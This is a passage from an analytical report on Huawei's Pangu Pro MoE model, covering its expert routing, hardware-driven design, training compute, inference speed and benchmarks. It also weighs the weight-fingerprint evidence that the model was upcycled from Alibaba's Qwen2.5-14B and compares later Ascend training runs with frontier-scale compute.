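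Huawei hasn't used expert groups in every model. Earlier in May 2025, Tang, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) described a much larger model in *Pangu Ultra MoE*. Its router can choose experts without group limits, and software evens out the work by predicting each expert's load from recent batches and periodically reassigning experts to chips. They report that this can cut the imbalance between devices by 80–90% in models with many small experts, and that it raised MFU by a relative 10%. They also found that a stronger balancing penalty led to a higher training loss in a 20-billion-parameter test model, so balancing with a penalty can reduce quality. The model card for *openPangu-R-72B-2512*, a later Huawei model of nearly the same size as Pangu Pro MoE, describes a choice of eight from 80 experts and mentions no groups. It says that Huawei balances the load by adjusting a bias for each expert,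 which suggests a return to routing without groups.

### Dimensions chosen by simulating the hardware

Huawei chose the dimensions of Pangu Pro MoE to make inference (running the finished model) fast on two Ascend products, the 300I Duo card and the 800I A2 server. The engineers first ruled out sizes that a single server couldn't run fast enough, then drew up a shortlist from experience. They then used a simulator to estimate how long each operation would take on the two products and to search for the best way to divide each candidate among the chips.

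The candidates had 60–80 billion parameters, 40–64 layers, 32–64 routed experts and a hidden state of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. A wider hidden state makes each message between chips longer, and extra layers add more messages. The chosen design has 48 layers, a hidden state of 5,120, and 40 query heads and eight key-value heads for attention. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B has the same four values.

The published dimensions are consistent with the parameter counts. Each expert has three 5,120 by 1,344 matrices, or about 20.6 million parameters. With 68 experts in each of 48 layers, that makes 67.4 billion. Attention adds 3.0 billion, and the tables that convert between tokens and hidden states add 1.6 billion, for a total of 72.0 billion. Each token uses only 12 experts per layer, which brings the activated parameters to 16.5 billion. Four of those 12 are the shared experts, so the grouping rule applies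 only to the other eight.

The simulator ranked designs by throughput, and Tang and colleagues don't describe training the runners-up to see whether any of them gave better answers.

### Training on about 4,000 chips

Pre-training covered 9.6 trillion tokens of general text, 3 trillion with an emphasis on reasoning and a final 0.4 trillion of the highest-quality material. The rule of six puts the compute at

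6 × 16.5 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

That is about an eighth of Pangu Ultra's total. Huawei's model card, *盘古 Pro MoE*, gives 15 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion, which would raise the figure to 1.5 × 10²⁴.

Tang and colleagues report a 35% relative rise in MFU without stating the baseline. The rise could be from 20% to 27%, or from 30% to about 40%. It also reflects several changes, including a new division of the model among the chips, less traffic between servers and faster low-level routines, so it doesn't show how much the grouping helped.

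*Pangu Ultra MoE* is the best available guide to the missing figure. The model has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token. Huawei reached an MFU of 30.0% with it on about 6,000 NPUs, up from 18.9% on about 4,000. The dense Pangu Ultra reached 52%, but an MoE has to send tokens back and forth between experts on different chips, and it does less arithmetic for each parameter it stores.

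The 30.0% is hard to reproduce exactly. Huawei reports a speed of 1.46 million tokens per second. At six operations per activated parameter for each token, that is only about 22% of a 256-TFLOPS peak. Huawei may have also counted the work of relating tokens to one another, which this estimate leaves out. The baseline figure exceeds its estimate by almost the same proportion, so a consistent difference in counting is more likely than a mistake. If Pangu Pro MoE also ran at 30% of a 256-TFLOPS peak, its training would have taken about seven weeks without interruptions.

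Grouping reduced imbalance during training but did not eliminate it. Tang and colleagues measured how long devices spent sorting tokens by expert and carrying out the experts' first matrix multiplication. With grouping, the largest gap between devices shrank by "over 50%".

Equal token counts don't guarantee equal times, partly because the Ascend matrix unit processes matrices in blocks of 16 by 16. If two experts on a chip receive 16 tokens each, the tokens fill two blocks, but if the same 32 tokens split into 17 and 15, the chip needs three.

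The chips may also have processed different numbers of tokens. In training, the engineers divided the model eight ways within a server and also split the experts two ways. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes a similar arrangement that keeps each expert whole and spreads the experts across both divisions. If Pangu Pro MoE followed the same plan, each layer's 64 experts sat on 16 chips, four to a chip, and each group of eight occupied two chips. Each token would then use only one chip of each pair, and the routing rule would not ensure that the two chips received equal loads.

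### Speed in use

Tang and colleagues compared the finished model with two dense models, identified only by size. They used four accelerators in an 800I A2 server, gave each request 2,048 tokens of input, and aimed to produce each new token within 100 milliseconds. They also compressed Pangu Pro MoE's weights and intermediate results to 8 bits, which lowered its score by less than one point on each of four benchmarks.

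| Model | Requests at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE | 1 | 18.4 | 14 |
| 32B dense | 1 | 16.3 | 15 |
| 72B dense | 1 | 26.9 | 9 |
| Pangu Pro MoE | 456 | 99.3 | 1,148 |
| 32B dense | 336 | 86.3 | 973 |
| 72B dense | 228 | 97.7 | 583 |
| Pangu Pro MoE with multi-token prediction | 584 | 95.6 | 1,528 |

Under heavy load, Pangu Pro MoE produces almost twice as many tokens as the dense model of the same total size and 18% more than the 32-billion-parameter one. The 18% may slightly overstate the lead, because the smaller model was running at 86 milliseconds per token, still below the latency limit. If a larger batch brought it to the limit and its time per token kept growing at the same rate, it would produce about 1,000 tokens per second, and Pangu's lead would drop to about 15%. However, there might not have been enough memory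 for a larger batch.

With a single request, Pangu Pro MoE is slightly slower than the 32-billion-parameter model, although it uses about half as many parameters per token. Communication and other overheads presumably cancel out the benefit. Pangu Pro MoE's advantage is clearer when it processes a prompt, since it can handle many tokens together. With two prompts of 2,048 tokens, it processed 4,828 tokens per second per card, 42% more than the 32-billion-parameter model.

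The highest figure, 1,528, depends on multi-token prediction, in which an extra module drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, then accepts or rejects them. Tang and colleagues obtained the result at "a high acceptance rate", which they don't quantify, and they give no figure for a dense model using the same technique.

On the cheaper 300I Duo, Pangu Pro MoE produced 201 tokens per second per card, or 321 with multi-token prediction. Huawei calls this an excellent ratio of cost to performance but gives no prices. The tests show that a sparse model can serve many users efficiently on Ascend. Huawei reports no comparison with a freely routed MoE of the same size, so it is unclear how much of that efficiency comes from grouping. It also reports no measurements on chips from Nvidia, Ascend's main rival.

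### Benchmark results

According to the abstract, Pangu Pro MoE outperforms Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba. As of May 2025, it did so on 10 of the 17 tests in Huawei's table, leading by 0.4 points or less on four of them.

| Test | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 54.8 | 49.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 82.6 | 78.6 |
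| CMMLU (Chinese knowledge) | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.6 | 62.6 |

Pangu Pro MoE did best on tests of knowledge and trailed Qwen3-32B on programming and both AIME competitions, even though three-quarters of its fine-tuning examples were reasoning tasks. The gap on each AIME was less than one problem. This pattern would fit a model that has more than twice as many parameters to store facts but uses only half as many on each token, though differences in training data could also explain it. Pangu Pro MoE is more fairly described as roughly level with Qwen3-32B, with half the activated parameters, than as outperforming it.

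Before post-training, the Pangu Pro MoE base model has the best score of the five models in the report's table on 11 of the 19 tests. The report's text names Qwen3-32B among the rivals, but the table lists the older Qwen2.5-32B instead, so Huawei's evidence of a lead at this stage is against the previous generation of Qwen.

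## Outside evidence: the Qwen dispute and later training on Ascend

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI argued that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba. Upcycling means starting a new model, often an MoE, from the trained weights of an existing one instead of from random numbers.

The accusation matters for the hardware question as well as for copyright. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six, training Qwen2.5-14B took up to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, compared with an estimated 1.3 × 10²⁴ for Pangu Pro MoE. If the accusation is true, Ascend chips may have done less than half of the computing behind the finished model, and its benchmark scores are poor evidence of what training on Ascend alone can achieve. Huawei could still have trained the model on 13 trillion tokens using 4,000 Ascend chips,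 but readers would have less reason to trust its report of that run.

### A fingerprint from the attention weights

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out HonestAGI's case. Each attention step uses four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix feeds the result back into the hidden state. The group compared two models as follows:

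1. For each matrix in each layer, calculate the standard deviation of all its entries.
2. List these values from the first layer to the last. A 48-layer model gives four series of 48 numbers.
3. Subtract each series' mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that only the shape of the curve remains.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves, where 1 means identical shapes and 0 means no linear relationship.

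The correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models the group compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

The group also tried the method on models with known parents. The closest parallel to Pangu is Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its curves still resembled its parent's, but Yoon and colleagues show this only in a graph, without a correlation. They also give only a graph for the feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, which they call remarkably similar.

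The paper lists six names but no employer, and the only contact is a group email address. It also contains careless errors, such as crediting ProFLingo, another fingerprinting method, to the wrong researchers. None of this invalidates the correlations, which anyone can recalculate from the public weights.

### How much a score of 0.927 proves

Pangu Pro MoE shares dimensions with Qwen2.5-14B, which would have made upcycling easier because Huawei could have copied the attention matrices unchanged. But the width and head counts are common choices that Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B also use, and matching dimensions alone don't produce matching curves.

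The feed-forward layers match less closely. Qwen2.5-14B's are 13,824 units wide, which is not a multiple of the 1,344-unit width of each Pangu expert. To reuse them, Huawei would have had to select a subset of Qwen's units for each expert, which is feasible but takes more work than copying whole layers. The four published correlations also cover only the attention weights, which are about 4% of Pangu's parameters. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) found that a different weight statistic separated independently trained models better in the feed-forward layers than in attention.

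Each series also has only 48 values, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. A correlation of 0.927 would be almost impossible by chance if the values were independent, but smooth curves correlate easily. For example, a straight line and a parabola that both rise from the first layer to the last have a correlation of about 0.97.

Later research shows that this is a practical problem. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested HonestAGI's statistic, which they call the "parameter distribution fingerprint" (PDF), on 27 pairs of models from different developers. Five of these unrelated pairs scored above 0.927, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at 0.952. The highest score was 0.956.

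The two sets of scores may not be on the same scale, because Chen and colleagues describe theirs in one figure as normalized to between 0 and 1. If they converted each correlation r to (r + 1)/2, their highest-scoring unrelated pair would have an r of 0.912, and the correlation between Pangu and Qwen would be slightly higher than all 27. This would also explain why Chen and colleagues' background scores are higher than HonestAGI's.

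Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B score 0.984, or 0.968 after undoing that possible conversion, even though Meta trained them separately. This is a problem for HonestAGI's argument on either scale, because similar training methods at one developer may be enough to produce similar curves. Huawei and Alibaba are different companies, but Huawei could have followed methods that Alibaba had published.

Known descendants in the same study score at least 0.997, but those models had only gone through post-training, which changes weights far less than 13 trillion tokens of pre-training would.

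In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the statistic on harder cases, using 60 related and 90 unrelated model pairs. A related pair outscored an unrelated one about 96% of the time. At a threshold allowing at most 1% false positives, the statistic detected eight of ten upcycled models but only three of ten that had undergone long continued pre-training. The longest continuation was 5.5 trillion tokens, less than half of what Huawei reports for Pangu Pro MoE, so a low score would not have ruled out that Huawei's model was derived from Qwen.

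The statistic did much better on LeaFBench, a benchmark for tracing models. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) report in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that it classified 99.6% of cases correctly, but they note that the benchmark lacks some comparisons, including pruned and enlarged models. A value of 0.927 is high enough to justify an investigation, but the statistic can't reliably distinguish inherited weights from similar training.

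### Tests that could settle the question

More specific methods compare the weights directly instead of summarising each matrix as one number. AWM, a method by Zeng and colleagues, first matches up the dimensions of two models' hidden states, using the embeddings of tokens that both models share. It then compares their query and key matrices layer by layer. On a scale where identical models score 100, no unrelated pair scored above 1.5, and the method separated all 60 related pairs from the 90 unrelated ones. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer GPU. The test did not include Pangu Pro MoE.

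Zhang and Goldstein look for the rotation that best maps one model's token embeddings onto the other's. If one model descends from the other, this rotation should be close to a reordering of the dimensions or to no change. They then calculate how likely such a close match would be by chance. To check that the method detects shared weights and not shared data, they trained small models from different random starting points and found no significant match, even between models trained on the same text.

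Zhang and Goldstein also tested whether changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, could hide a model's origin, since Pangu and Qwen use different tokenizers. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei gave random embeddings to the tokens that didn't match. Zhang and Goldstein replaced the tokenizer of a small Qwen model, set all its embeddings to zero and resumed training. After 1.64 billion tokens they found no significant match with the original, but after 4.82 billion their method correctly matched all 896 dimensions. A new tokenizer would probably not have hidden Pangu's origin after trillions of tokens of training.

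Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and labelled it "of unclear origin". They present the results as a heat map, and in their discussion they draw no conclusion about where Pangu came from.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) say in *modelDNA* that HonestAGI's repository was taken down and that no neutral party could rerun its numbers. The second claim is too strong, since Huawei published the weights and Zhang and Goldstein analysed them. Writing a year after the dispute began, Bin Adil and Aamir mention no ruling by Alibaba, a court or an independent auditor. Their tool uses HonestAGI's statistic alongside three other kinds of evidence, and they treat even a strong match as statistical consistency rather than proof.

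### Huawei's denial and the anonymous post

Noah's Ark Lab responded on 5 July 2025 that it had developed and trained Pangu Pro MoE on Ascend, and had not made it by further training another company's model. The lab claimed only that the model was the first mixture-of-experts model "of the same specification" designed for Ascend, so the earlier PanGu-Σ doesn't contradict the claim.

Critics had also found Qwen copyright notices in the released code. The lab said that some basic components drew on open-source code from other models, and that it had labelled this code as the licences required. This is plausible because code for an attention layer specifies calculations and contains no trained weights, so a developer can reuse it and still train a model from scratch. The notices are therefore weak evidence of upcycling. Saved copies of the model from early in training would be much better evidence,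 because they could show whether it started from random weights.

Soon afterwards, someone claiming to work on Pangu posted a long account on GitHub. The anonymous author alleged that colleagues under pressure to catch up had repackaged rivals' models, including Qwen, as Huawei's own. The account is unverified. It contains specific claims that investigators can check, but adds little to the evidence from the weights.

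### Later models trained on Ascend

The dispute concerns one model, and developers have reported several more training runs on Ascend since then. openPangu-2.0-Pro, the 505-billion-parameter version of Huawei's openPangu 2.0, activates 18 billion parameters per token. Huawei trained it on 34 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 18 × 10⁹ × 34 × 10¹² ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

This is almost three times the estimate for Pangu Pro MoE but only about a third of the estimate for Pangu Ultra. A cluster like Pangu Ultra's, running at the 30% MFU that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, would need about 68 days of uninterrupted training. The model is therefore evidence that Huawei can repeat a long training run with a much larger sparse model, but not that it has scaled up its computing.

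Huawei released training code for openPangu 2.0 in September 2026. Outsiders with access to enough Ascend servers can use such code to measure speed and stability themselves. Reproducing the model would also require the training data and a very large cluster.

China Telecom, a state-owned telecommunications company, reportedly trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters that appeared in November 2026, on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. Pangu Ultra was trained on the same number of Ascend chips, but the 910C is a newer type with two dies. A successful run by a customer would show that training on Ascend doesn't depend entirely on Huawei's own model developers, though Huawei's engineers may have helped. Estimating the compute used would also require the number of activated parameters and the number of training tokens.

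Evidence from DeepSeek is more mixed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*, that the company had failed to complete a successful training run on Ascend even with Huawei engineers on site. According to the newspaper's sources, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. In June 2026 a DeepSeek model was post-trained on Ascend. This is an advance on using the chips only for inference, but post-training usually takes much less computation than pre-training, so it doesn't show that the earlier problems with pre-training are solved.

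### The distance from frontier compute

All the Ascend training runs with enough published detail to estimate their compute are small compared with the largest American runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. That is about 47 times as much compute as Pangu Ultra and more than 130 times as much as openPangu-2.0-Pro. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so this is a conservative comparison for late 2026.

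Pangu Ultra's cluster would take more than 14 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs at its estimated speed. Finishing in 100 days would require about 435,000 of the same chips, if efficiency didn't fall as the cluster grew. Efficiency probably would fall, because larger clusters have more communication to manage and more parts that can fail.

Newer Ascend chips are faster, but China's largest sites still have far less computing capacity than America's. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI says China has plenty of energy for such sites. Chip supply is the tighter constraint, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones do less work per unit of energy.
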